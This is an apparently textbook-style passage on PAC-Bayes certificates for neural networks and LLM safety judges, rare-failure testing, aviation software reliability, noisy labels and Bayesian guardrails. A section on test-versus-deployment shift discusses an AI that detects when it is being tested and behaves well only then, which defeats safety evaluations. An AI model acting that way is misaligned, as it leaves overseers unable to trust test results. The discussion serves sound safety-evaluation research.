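The temperature experiments compare test scores. A certificate would limit the error rate using the training data alone, but for neural networks the standard formulas give absurd numbers. For Alquier's classifier with 1,000,100 weights of −1 or +1, a uniform prior and 10,000 training images, the gap between risk and empirical risk at δ = 0.05 is

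√( log(2^1,000,100 / 0.05) / 20,000 ) ≈ 5.9

which limits the error rate to 590% even with no training errors. (The tutorial prints 13.58, but its own formula gives 5.9.)

The Seeger–Maurer bound never exceeds 100%. With no training errors, it limits the error rate to about 1 − 2^(−b/n), where b is the KL divergence in bits (the usual value divided by log 2) and n is the number of training examples. One bit per example gives a limit of 50%, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. A limit of 10% requires about 0.15 bits per example. The binary network has 100 bits per image, and even with a million images its limit would be 50%.

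Better measures of network size do not solve this. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues found in 2017 that ordinary training reaches almost zero training error on photographs even when the labels are random. A bound that depends only on the architecture, sample size and training error therefore has the same value for real and random labels. With two classes, that value must be about 50% or more, because the true error rate on random labels is 50%. A useful bound has to depend on which weights the training found.

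### Random weights around a trained network

The first informative certificates for networks with more weights than training examples came from Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. Their idea was that training finds good solutions only where many nearby settings of the weights are nearly as good. The posterior can then be a broad normal distribution around the trained network, and a broad posterior is cheap. If the prior for one weight has mean w₀ and variance v, and the posterior has mean w and variance s, that weight adds

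½ [ s/v − 1 + (w − w₀)²/v + log(v/s) ]

to the KL divergence. A weight that has not moved and can be as noisy as the prior costs nothing. A weight that must be precise to within 1% of the prior's standard deviation costs 4.1 even if it has not moved, so a million such weights would cost 68 per image on a dataset of 60,000.

Langford and Caruana had used this approach in 2001 on networks with two hidden units. They varied one weight at a time to see how much noise each could tolerate. In a large network hardly any single weight matters, so this test does not show which weights need to be precise. Dziugaite and Roy instead started from the trained network and used gradient descent to adjust all the means and variances together, minimising a version of the PAC-Bayes bound. They centred the prior on the random weights from which training had started, because a trained network is usually closer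 to those than to zero. They chose the prior's variance from a grid after seeing the data, and accounted for this choice by splitting δ across the grid.

On a two-class version of the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, the PAC-Bayes bounds on error ranged from 16% to 22%, depending on the architecture, while bounds from held-out data were around 3%. If random draws from the posterior err on 3% of 60,000 images, a 16% bound allows a KL divergence between posterior and prior of about 5,350. For a network with a million weights, that is about 0.005 per weight, so nearly all of them must be almost as noisy as under the prior. The bound applies to a network that draws new weights from the posterior for every prediction, not to the trained network at the posterior's centre.

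Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks*, reduced the MNIST certificate to 2.79%, with a test error of about 2%. They optimised tighter bounds, but gained most from training the prior on part of the data and computing the bound on the rest. Much of the learning then happens in the prior. Using their code, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, trained a network on 20% of the MNIST training images before adding noise to the weights. The final KL divergence was only 4.7, and the certificate was 2.3%, with a test error of 0.8%. For CIFAR-10 they used 60% or 70% of the images for the prior. The KL divergence was 1.6, the certificate 14.0% and the test error 11.3%. When the divergence is this small, the bound is close to an ordinary test of the pretrained network on the remaining images.

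### How much the Gaussian approximation costs

These posteriors are Gaussians with independent weights, not the Gibbs posterior that minimises the bound. Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin proved that, for linear classifiers, the best Gaussian approximation approaches the lowest risk at the same rate as the Gibbs posterior. But two methods with the same rate can have very different certificates at a given sample size, and training may not find the best Gaussian.

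Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, measured the difference on MNIST. They sampled from the Gibbs posterior of small networks at η = 1, with a data-independent prior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs the gradient of the loss, so they used a bounded cross-entropy in the Gibbs posterior and then certified the error rate. The best posterior for the error rate itself could therefore give a tighter bound.

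The hard part is the KL divergence, because the samples do not reveal the normalising constant Z. Ujváry and colleagues obtain it by sampling at many temperatures. If E_γ[r] is the average empirical risk under the Gibbs posterior with total weight γ, then −log Z grows with γ at the rate E_γ[r]. Adding up from 0 to λ gives

KL(ρ̂‖π) = ∫₀^λ ( E_γ[r] − E_λ[r] ) dγ

The KL divergence is the area between the curve of average empirical risk and its final height. For the four classifiers at λ = 40, the area under the curve is 5.00 and the rectangle below the final height has area 40 × 0.107 = 4.29. The difference is 0.71, the KL divergence found earlier.

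The table shows the results for 0-1 loss at δ = 0.05. "Thinned" certificates are computed from only widely spaced samples, which are assumed to be independent. "Conservative" certificates replace the estimated KL divergence with a ceiling computed from the Gaussian.

| Task | Images | Test error: Gaussian, Gibbs | Gaussian certificate | Gibbs, thinned | Gibbs, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
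| Odd or even digit | 60,000 | 9.3%, 4.2% | 16.4% | 10.8% | 11.8% |
| Ten digits, 14 × 14 pixels | 60,000 | 13.1%, 7.2% | 23.8% | 18.6% | 19.2% |
| Ten digits, full size | 60,000 | 12.0%, 6.9% | 20.7% | 17.6% | 18.8% |
| Ten digits, full size | 30,000 | 12.6%, 9.7% | 23.0% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

The gap is 5 to 6 points on two of the tasks and almost zero on the last. With the looser bound for which this posterior is optimal, the gap reaches 10 points on the odd-or-even task. On that task the Gibbs posterior was almost twice as far from the prior (a KL divergence of 0.0195 per image, compared with 0.0105), but it fitted the data so much better that the bound was still lower.

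None of the Gibbs figures is strictly a certificate. Even the conservative version assumes that the sampled distribution is not much further from the Gibbs posterior than the Gaussian is, and no finite run can confirm that. Ujváry and colleagues found good agreement between four separate chains, which is evidence of convergence but not proof. The estimates also differ a good deal. A third method, which relies on large-sample theory, gives 7.0% for the odd-or-even task, implying a KL divergence of about 0.008 per image, less than half the value Ujváry and colleagues report. The size of the gap is therefore less certain than its direction, which is well supported.

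### Networks that can fit random labels

The same area distinguishes real labels from random ones. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil, 2025) studies Gibbs posteriors with λ so large that the training error is near zero whatever the labels are. Earlier bounds for the Gibbs posterior grow roughly like λ/n and are vacuous once λ exceeds n, but the area can stay small at any λ. If the average loss drops quickly at small λ, larger λ adds little area. With random labels the loss drops slowly, so the area is large even though the final training error is the same.

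With 8,000 examples and no training errors, an area of about 830 gives a limit of 10%, and an area of about 5,500 gives a limit of 50%. The area would reach 5,500 if the average loss stayed at 0.5 until λ = 11,000.

Maurer and colleagues tested this on two-class versions of MNIST (digits 0 to 4 or 5 to 9) and CIFAR-10 (animals or vehicles), with 2,000 to 8,000 examples and networks of at least 392,500 weights. They sampled with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to ordinary training steps, at values of λ up to 64,000. On MNIST with real labels, the training error fell from 50% to 17% by λ = 500. With random labels, the training error eventually fell to about 10% or less, but the bound correctly stayed above 50%.

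The limits on real labels were close to the test errors, but they depend on an unproven correction. Maurer and colleagues estimate that guaranteeing the sampler reaches the Gibbs posterior would require a step size of about 10^(−7), which is impractical. They therefore train the same network on random labels, where the true error is known to be 50%. They find the smallest factor by which they can multiply the random-label area and still get a limit of at least 50%, and then multiply the real-label area by the same factor. This assumes that the sampler's errors distort both areas in the same proportion. The factor was 0.77 for MNIST and 0.89 for CIFAR-10, so the correction lowered the limits. The corrected limits held in every case they tried, which makes the method a promising way to predict test error, but the 95% guarantee no longer applies.

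### Priors made from short descriptions

Compression avoids sampling. Suppose a code assigns each model its own string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the values 2^(−length) sum to at most 1 over all the strings, so they can serve as prior weights. A posterior that puts all its weight on one model with a b-bit description then has a KL divergence of at most b log 2. The code must be fixed before the data are seen, but the learner may use any method to search for a model with a short description.

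Zhou and colleagues applied this to neural networks in 2019. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes compression bounds so tight that they can explain generalization*, trained networks in a small random subspace, so that a short list of coordinates determines every weight, and rounded those coordinates to a few values. In *Non-vacuous generalization bounds for large language models* (2024), they combined the subspace with LoRA, which freezes a model's weight matrices and adds a product of two thin matrices to each. The resulting bounds limit the error in predicting the next token (a word or part of one) of text from the same source, but do not limit how often the model makes false statements. Their later work counts tokens instead of documents as examples, which makes n far larger.

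Pretraining helps here as well. Bazinet and colleagues pretrained an image classifier on half of the CIFAR-10 training images, then trained a compressed update to it, of about 0.03 kilobytes, on the rest. The bound on the error was 20.2%, and the test error was 15.0%. They note that the bound favoured an update so small that it improved the pretrained network little, if at all.

A language model can also supply the prior directly when the learner is choosing a prompt. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the prompt's text. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) describes a search for a prompt that would make Gemini 2.0 Flash recognise hate speech. The prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" has a KL divergence of 39.6 when the prior model is given no context. When the model is first given a sentence describing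 the task, the divergence falls to 26.9, and the bound on the error for 160 examples falls from 82% to 64%. A search that minimised the bound itself found "Is this hate speech?", with a KL divergence of 17.4, a training error of 13.1%, a test error of 11.2% and a reported bound of 46.8%. (The paper's printed formula gives 61% for these inputs, and the Seeger–Maurer bound gives 37%.) A search for accuracy alone found a longer prompt with a lower training error of 8.7%, but its KL divergence was 83.3 and its bound for 160 examples was 95%. Its test error was 14.1%, but the confidence intervals of all the test errors overlap.

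### Certificates for safety judges

The most extensive set of certificates for language models covers safety judges, models that read a prompt and another model's response and decide whether the exchange is safe. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) adapted five existing judges to four datasets in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. The judges were Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion.

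The datasets range from 792 to 300,567 training examples. Egida, the smallest, contains attempts to trick ten open models into unsafe answers. OpenAI Moderation has only user prompts. Aegis and BeaverTails each contain responses from a single model. For each dataset, the judge's risk is its average loss on further exchanges from the same prompts and generator.

Lamb and colleagues fine-tuned each judge in the usual way, rounded the learned numbers to 2 or 4 bits and compressed the result. They computed the certificate on the same examples used for training, which is allowed because the theorem holds for every judge at once. The frozen base model is part of the decoder, so its billions of weights do not count toward the compressed size. Leaving them out is valid only if the base model did not learn from the examples used in the bound. All four datasets are public, and Lamb and colleagues say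 only that they are not aware of any overlap with the base models' training data.

They compared five kinds of update. Ordinary LoRA learns the most numbers, and on BeaverTails its descriptions take 0.8 million to 28 million bits, or at least about 2.7 bits per example. LoRA-XS learns one small square matrix for each weight matrix. The other three are versions of TinyLoRA, which learns as few as one number for each weight matrix or, in the "tied" version, one for each layer.

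With one 2-bit number for each of 32 layers, the weights take 64 bits. Each layer also needs a scale to turn its rounded value back into a weight. At 16 bits each, the 32 scales add 512 bits, for a total of 576. Lamb and colleagues' variant, LoRA-GT, uses one scale for the whole model, which reduces the total to 80 bits. The update then moves each layer's number up, down or not at all, with the same step size for every layer.

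Such a certificate can be worked out by hand. The description must also include its own length, which takes 11 bits for an 80-bit string in the Elias delta code. The KL divergence is then at most

(80 + 11) × log 2 = 63.1

The paper's version of the Seeger–Maurer bound has a fixed term of log((2 + √(2n))/δ), which is 6.7 for n = 792. The total is then 69.8, or 0.088 per example. For a judge that errs on 10% of the training examples, the largest p with kl(0.10|p) ≤ 0.088 is 26.9%. For n = 300,567, the fixed term is 9.7, the total per example is 0.00024 and the largest p is 10.7%. With the 576-bit version, these limits would be 59% and 11.7%, so the single scale matters a great deal for the smallest dataset and very little for the largest.

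The published certificates also include the bits for the random seed, a flag for the compression method and a record of the chosen configuration. If these add 16 bits, the limit for n = 792 rises from 26.9% to 28.5%. At a training error of 17%, the limit would be 37.6%, within the range that Lamb and colleagues report. Their results for ordinary LoRA and LoRA-GT across the five judges follow.

| Dataset | Examples | Test error, ordinary LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certificate, LoRA-GT | Brier certificate, LoRA-GT |
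|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% | 0.307–0.337 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% | 0.217–0.267 |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% | 0.142–0.224 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% | 0.129–0.160 |

Ordinary LoRA had a vacuous certificate in every case, and LoRA-GT had the tightest in all 40 combinations of judge, dataset and loss. The size of the base model mattered much less than the length of the update. On BeaverTails, the certificate was 17.4% for the smallest judge and 16.9% for the largest Qwen3Guard. Lamb and colleagues found that 2-bit rounding gave the tightest bounds on the two small datasets and 4-bit rounding on the two large ones, where a few dozen extra bits loosen the bound less than the errors from coarse rounding do.

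On BeaverTails the certificates are within about two points of the test error, which is close for a model with billions of weights. But LoRA-GT, the update that makes this possible, gives every judge in the table a higher test error than ordinary LoRA does, and on Egida some judges make almost twice as many errors.

The Brier loss is the squared difference between the judge's probability that an exchange is unsafe and the outcome, coded 1 or 0. A judge that always answered 50% would score 0.25, so the Egida certificates do not rule out a judge worse than that. Lamb and colleagues present the Brier certificates as guarantees for both accuracy and calibration. The expected Brier loss is the mean squared calibration error plus the remaining uncertainty in the outcome. Neither part can be negative, so a limit on the total also limits the calibration error, though loosely. The best Brier certificate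 in the table, 0.129, limits the root-mean-square gap between stated probability and actual frequency to √0.129, or 36 percentage points.

### Comparison with a held-out test set

Anyone with labelled data could instead set some examples aside and test the finished judge on them. With m held-out examples and a single fixed judge, the limit p satisfies kl(error rate|p) = log(1/δ)/m, which has no term for the KL divergence from a prior. At δ = 0.05, 34 held-out examples with a 10% error rate give the same 26.9% limit as the 80-bit certificate with all 792. For the largest dataset, about 12,400 held-out examples, or 4% of the total, are enough to match its certificate.

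Lamb and colleagues ran this comparison while holding out between 0.1% and 50% of the data. The held-out limits became tighter than the PAC-Bayes certificates at a share of about 10% on the two small datasets and 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails the two stayed within three points of each other. PAC-Bayes had its largest advantage, up to 27 points, on Egida, but the smallest share there is a single example.

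A held-out set can also certify the better judge. On Egida, the ordinary LoRA version of the smallest Qwen3Guard made 17 errors on 196 test examples. The held-out bound on its true error rate is 14.4%, or 16.2% after correcting for picking the best of six configurations on the same examples. For the same base model, the PAC-Bayes bound is 100% with ordinary LoRA and 36.7% with LoRA-GT.

Lamb and colleagues offer two replies. The first is that a PAC-Bayes certificate lets the learner train on all the data, which matters when labels are scarce. This is an advantage in principle, but their experiment suggests that it was small here. They chose among LoRA-GT configurations for the smaller Llama Guard either by the tightest certificate, after training on all the data, or by the error on a held-out tenth. The average test error was 21.7% with the certificate and 20.9% with the held-out tenth. An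 update with so few learned parameters probably gains little from more training data.

Their other reply is that a held-out limit depends only on the error rate and the number of examples, whereas a PAC-Bayes certificate shows which properties of a model go with good generalisation. Ranking the five kinds of update by description length did give the same order as ranking them by certificate in 39 of 40 cases. But description length is a term in the certificate, so the rankings would match even if it had no effect on real performance. Ordinary LoRA has by far the longest descriptions, yet the lowest test errors. The results do show that a few dozen bits are enough to adapt a capable judge reasonably well, which indicates how much of the task the base model could already do.

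### From the certified model to the original

The certificates in the judge study apply to the compressed judge, which a company could deploy as it is. In other cases the user wants to keep the original network and has a certificate only for a compressed or randomised relative. Bazinet and colleagues connect the two with a simple observation: whenever the original is wrong, either the relative is wrong too or the two disagree. So

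R(original) ≤ R(relative) + probability that they disagree

Estimating the disagreement requires fresh inputs but no labels. The experiments used 20% of the training images for this, and all the bounds hold with 99% probability.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Test error of the original network | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| Certificate of the compressed relative | 2.5% | 20.2% |
| Resulting limit for the original | 3.5% | 35.1% |
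| Certificate of the randomised relative | 2.3% | 14.0% |
| Resulting limit for the original | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Limit via a copy trained on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the limits for the original network are much looser than the certificates for its relatives, because the original performs much better than they do and often disagrees with them. Bounds that apply directly to the original were far looser still, and one based on the size of its weights exceeded 10^21 percent. In the last row, the relative is a copy trained on a random part of the data, and its certificate comes from an ordinary test on the rest. This gave the tightest limit on both datasets.

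If the images in the disagreement set had labels, the relative would be unnecessary. A direct test on about 9,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with a 5.8% error rate would put an upper bound of about 6.6% on the true error rate. The disagreement method is useful when unlabelled inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive.

The disagreement limit is also useful without a certificate. Bazinet and colleagues trained two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, to classify Amazon reviews, then rounded their weights to 4 bits. The limit on disagreement between the rounded and full-precision versions was about 2%, so rounding changes the error rate by at most about two percentage points, even though both versions are too large for an informative certificate.

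## Claims that are hard to test: rare failures, new conditions and missing labels

The tightest certificates for safety judges guarantee only that the error rate is below about 17%. Developers and regulators often want much stronger assurances, such as a failure rate below one in a million, or good behaviour in situations that no dataset contains. The bounds remain valid for such claims, but the data needed to make them informative may be very expensive or may not exist.

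### How many trials a rare failure takes

Suppose that a fixed system fails on each independent trial with probability p. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million or more at 95% confidence, n must be large enough that a system with exactly that rate would get through with probability 5% at most:

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 3.0 million

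As a rule of thumb, the number of independent, failure-free trials needed to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below a given limit is about three divided by that limit. For a limit of one in a million, that is about 3 million trials, or about 4.7 million if one failure occurs during the test.

A PAC-Bayes certificate computed on the training data needs more error-free examples. With no training errors, the Seeger–Maurer bound falls below one in a million only when KL + log(2√n/δ) is less than about n/1,000,000. The table gives the number of error-free examples needed for δ = 0.05. A KL divergence of 63 is roughly that of the 80-bit safety-judge update.

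| Failure rate to rule out | Fixed system, fresh trials | Seeger–Maurer, KL = 0 | Seeger–Maurer, KL = 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8,200 | 72,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 11.8 million | 75.8 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 15.4 billion | 79.2 billion |

For a failure rate of one in a million, testing the finished system on fresh cases takes about 4% as much data as the 80-bit certificate.

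A system can meet the target and still be likely to fail such a test. One that fails once in two million trials satisfies the requirement but has only a 22% chance of getting through three million trials without a failure. A system needs a failure rate of one in ten million to pass 74% of the time.

The PAC-Bayes figures also bound only the posterior's average risk. That average can be one in a million when 1% of the models fail once in 10,000 cases and the rest never fail. Someone who draws one model and deploys it everywhere might have drawn one from that 1%.

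Three million trials is feasible for a language model. At ten seconds per trial, 1,000 copies running in parallel would finish in about eight hours. But a person who spent one minute checking each answer would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years.

### What engineers concluded about aircraft software

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago, because critical equipment on civil aircraft must usually have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the testing time for a similar target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies on test, the expected wait for one failure is still 114 years.

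They also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed six bugs. If the trend were log-linear, the program would reach the target once testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The extrapolation also assumes that the trend holds across eleven more orders of magnitude, which no experiment can confirm.

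The other shortcut is redundancy, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote. If three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, two of them fail together at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate of joint failures were 10⁻⁷ per hour, a test lasting 100 years would still have a more than 90% chance of showing none, and engineers who assumed independence would underestimate the rate by a factor of more than 300. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common than independence predicts.

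The same independence assumption can fail when one AI model checks another. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates underestimates how often they all fail at once.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with Bayes' rule. They assume that failures arrive at an unknown constant rate and put a prior on it. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that a program will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

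t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Under this prior, a system that has run without failure has an even chance of running for as long again. Showing a median time to failure of a billion hours therefore takes a billion hours of failure-free running. After three million trials without a failure, the same prior gives a 95% posterior probability that the failure rate is below one in a million, which matches the classical answer.

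A strong prior reduces the amount of testing needed, but most of the confidence then comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini describe someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours and can test for only a thousand. With the simplest prior of the type they use, this person must already believe the median is 999,000 hours, and the test adds the last 0.1%. They doubt that a good record can justify such a prior. If a development method has produced n ultra-reliable products in n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that the next one will be ultra-reliable is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 92%, so there is still a one in twelve chance that the next product will not be ultra-reliable.

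Nearly two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their basic message still held. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so doubts about the test equipment, and about the method for deciding whether an output is correct, had become more important. They also rejected the fixed limits others had attributed to them, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, because what can be shown depends on the system and the available evidence.

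### Proposals for certifying AI in 2026

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose applying the aviation approach to AI regulation. A public authority would first set the acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions the certificate covers. The developer would then estimate the system's failure rate by sampling, without access to its internals. For each test image, the method generates random variations, such as glare or sensor noise, and records the highest confidence the network gives to a wrong answer. It fits a normal distribution to these scores and estimates the failure probability from its tail. It then averages these probabilities over the images and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

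Their worked example is an automatic braking system with a target of 10⁻⁹, and they present no measurements for it. They point out that Hoeffding's inequality gives the sample size in advance. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, that size is

log(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images

even if every estimated failure probability is zero. At a billion images a second, this would take 73 years. The exact calculation for a system with no observed failures needs 4.6 billion independent trials, so most of the cost comes from the choice of inequality.

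The assumption that scores are normally distributed is a more serious difficulty. In tests on networks small enough for an exact calculation, the method was accurate to within 1%. This gives some confidence in the method for failure rates of several per cent, but is no evidence of its accuracy at one in a billion. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee does not hold when the scores are not normal, as often happens when they add typing errors to a language model's input. Their certificate also does not cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the stated range.

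Proof can reduce the sampling needed to test for rare failures. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, divide a program's inputs into regions, let an automated solver settle the regions it can, and sample only in the others. In their example, a safety monitor can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of the inputs. If the solver proves that the rest are safe, a failure rate below one in 5,700 within that region implies an overall rate below one in a million. Showing this takes about 17,000 failure-free trials in the region instead of three million across all inputs. In their experiments, the method needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling.

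The method requires a deterministic program, a known distribution of inputs, and logic simple enough for the solver. Large neural networks do not meet the last condition, since Levy and Perl note that exact verification becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. For language models, the distribution of inputs is also uncertain, and it matters most for rare inputs, where data are scarcest.

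A certificate also expires quickly if the system keeps changing. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs evidence, a definition of failure and a stated range of operating conditions, and that the evidence may expire when the model, its prompt or its tools change. A developer who updated a model every month and wanted to certify a one-in-a-million failure rate each time would need 36 million trials a year.

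### Differences that the data never touch

More data can reduce the uncertainty about a rare failure, as long as the failure sometimes occurs in the data. For behaviour that never comes up in the data, the Gibbs posterior depends entirely on the prior. The proof takes one line. For two models A and B,

ρ(A)/ρ(B) = π(A)/π(B) × exp( −λ[ r(A) − r(B) ] )

and if their empirical risks are equal, the exponential is 1 and the posterior odds are the prior odds.

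Suppose two models, A and B, answer a million ordinary questions identically and correctly. They differ only on one dangerous kind of request, which A refuses and B complies with, and the data contain no such requests. B's posterior probability then equals its prior probability, whether that was 50% or 1%. Raising λ doesn't change this, because λ multiplies the difference between their losses on the data, which is zero, so a cold posterior is no more certain about B than a warm one.

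The PAC-Bayes certificate is the same in both cases. The posterior equals the prior, so the KL divergence is zero, and the Seeger–Maurer bound limits the average error rate on new questions from the same source to about 11 in a million. The bound does not depend on whether the prior probability is 50% or 1%, although a user would care a great deal about the difference.

With many models, the posterior odds of a claim equal its prior odds times the average of exp(−λr) over the models for which the claim is true, divided by the average over those for which it is false. Data can therefore change the odds of an untested claim if the prior links it to something tested. Suppose the models that comply with dangerous requests also make ten more errors on ordinary questions than the others. At η = 0.2, the odds of compliance fall by a factor of e², about 7.4, which lowers a probability of 50% to 12%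 and one of 1% to 0.14%. But the link is part of the prior, and data without dangerous requests cannot show whether it is real.

For a neural network, the prior is usually a normal distribution over the weights, chosen for convenience. It implies a probability for every kind of behaviour, but those probabilities don't reflect anyone's considered beliefs about dangerous requests. Wenzel and colleagues drew image classifiers from such a prior, and the results were so implausible that the prior is a poor basis for answering the one question the data leave open.

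### Labels that may be wrong

A certificate limits how often a model disagrees with the recorded labels. If the model's answer is wrong, then either it differs from the label or the label is wrong too, so

P(model wrong) ≤ P(model disagrees with label) + P(label wrong)

Suppose a safety judge disagrees with 17% of the labels and 10% of the labels are wrong. The judge's true error rate can be anywhere from 7% to 27%. If the two kinds of error are independent and the questions have yes-or-no answers, the rate is about 9%. If the judge learned the annotators' mistakes in training and repeats them all, the rate is 27%. A bigger dataset with the same kind of labels does not narrow the range.

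Testing for rare failures requires far more accurate labels. If the checker misses half of all failures, three million trials with no reported failures show only that the failure rate is below two in a million. If it misses a whole category, such as a subtle error that the checker would make too, the trials provide no evidence about that category. The checker can also report failures that didn't happen. If it does so once in 10,000 answers, three million trials of a perfect system will produce about 300 false alarms, and someone has to investigate each one.

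Experts disagree on some questions, such as whether a piece of advice is harmful. As with pairs of classifiers, two experts who disagree on 20% of yes-or-no questions with a right answer have an average error rate of at least 10%. Their disagreement rate puts no upper limit on their error rate, because experts who always agree may share a mistake.

When no right answer is available, a certificate can only bound a model's disagreement with whoever supplied the labels. That may still be useful, but the Gibbs weights can become misleading. Suppose experts are evenly split on 40 of 200 questions, and the label for each question comes from one expert chosen at random. Two models agree on the other 160 questions and take opposite sides on all 40 disputed ones. Both have the same risk, but at η = 1 a lead of six errors gives one model odds of about 400 to 1 over the other. A lead at least that large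 occurs in about 43% of datasets, purely because of which experts labeled which questions. At η = 0.2, a lead of six errors gives odds of 3.3 to 1. Collecting several labels per question would reveal the split, and one could then reward models for reporting it as a probability.

### Tests that differ from real use

A test result depends on the mix of cases in the test. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, describes a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. It scores 94% on 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on 100 cats and 900 dogs. With the actual proportions in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, it would score 90.7%. Wiesbrock proposes that engineers list every relevant condition of use with its probability and draw test cases from the resulting model. This corrects the mix for the listed conditions, but leaves any condition that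 nobody thought of untested.

A harder case is a system that can tell whether it is being tested. The failure rate in real use exceeds the rate in tests by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of test cases and real cases. That distance is 2a − 1, where a is the best possible detector's accuracy on an equal mix of test and real cases. If the best detector is right 51% of the time, the difference is at most two percentage points. For the bound to be one in a million or less, the best detector must be right at most 50.00005% of the time. No practical experiment could establish this, because testing particular detectors gives only a lower limit on the best one's accuracy.

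The prior-odds argument also applies to a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Such a model has the same empirical risk on test data as one that always behaves well, so test results don't change the prior odds between them. Yoshua Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, calls this possibility the most concerning weakness of current safety tests, since a system might have a temporary incentive to behave well. In November 2026, Anthropic also said that a model's suspicion of being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Sampling cases from real use avoids the problem, but it detects failures only after they have happened.

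### Acting on the most alarming plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose checking each action as it comes up instead of certifying the whole system in advance. They use an ordinary Bayesian posterior, with η = 1, over theories of the world. Each theory gives a probability to every possible observation and to the event that a proposed action causes harm. A guardrail looks for plausible theories that give a high probability of harm, and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold.

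The prior-odds argument supports this approach. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but one has 99% of the posterior weight and predicts that an action is harmless, while the other has 1% and predicts certain harm. Averaging over the posterior gives a harm probability of 1%, which might be below the threshold for blocking the action. A guardrail that uses the more alarming theory puts the probability at 100% and blocks the action, because the data have not settled which theory is right.

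The theorems all assume that the set of theories is countable, that harm is a well-defined yes-or-no event, and that the guardrail has access to the exact posterior. Most importantly, they assume that one of the theories is true and has positive prior weight.

For i.i.d. observations, and if no two theories make identical predictions, the posterior converges on the true theory. From some point on, the true theory therefore has more weight than any other. Let w be a theory's posterior weight and h the harm probability it gives. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product w × h. Writing w₁ and h₁ for this theory and w* and h* for the true one,

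w* h₁ ≥ w₁ h₁ ≥ w* h*

The left inequality holds because the true theory has at least as much weight as the chosen one, and the right one holds because the guardrail picked the theory with the largest product. Dividing by w* gives h₁ ≥ h*, so the chosen theory does not understate the danger.

The result gives no figure for how many observations this takes, and before that point the guardrail can be wrong. For example, if the true theory has 10% of the weight and a harm probability of 50%, while a rival has 90% and 6%, multiplying weight by harm probability gives 5.0% for the true theory and 5.4% for the rival. The guardrail then picks the rival and reports 6%.

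The second theorem drops the i.i.d. assumption, which matters for an agent whose own actions affect what it observes next. It rests on the inverse of the true theory's posterior weight. Let P be that weight now, Pⱼ the weight of theory j, and pⱼ(z) the probability theory j gives to the next observation z, with p* for the true theory. After Bayes' rule, the average of the new inverse weight is

Σ p*(z) × [ Σⱼ Pⱼ pⱼ(z) ] / [ P p*(z) ] = (1/P) Σ Σⱼ Pⱼ pⱼ(z) ≤ 1/P

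where the outer sums run over the observations that the true theory allows. The inverse weight is therefore a supermartingale, and Ville's inequality applies as it did for the anytime bounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight.

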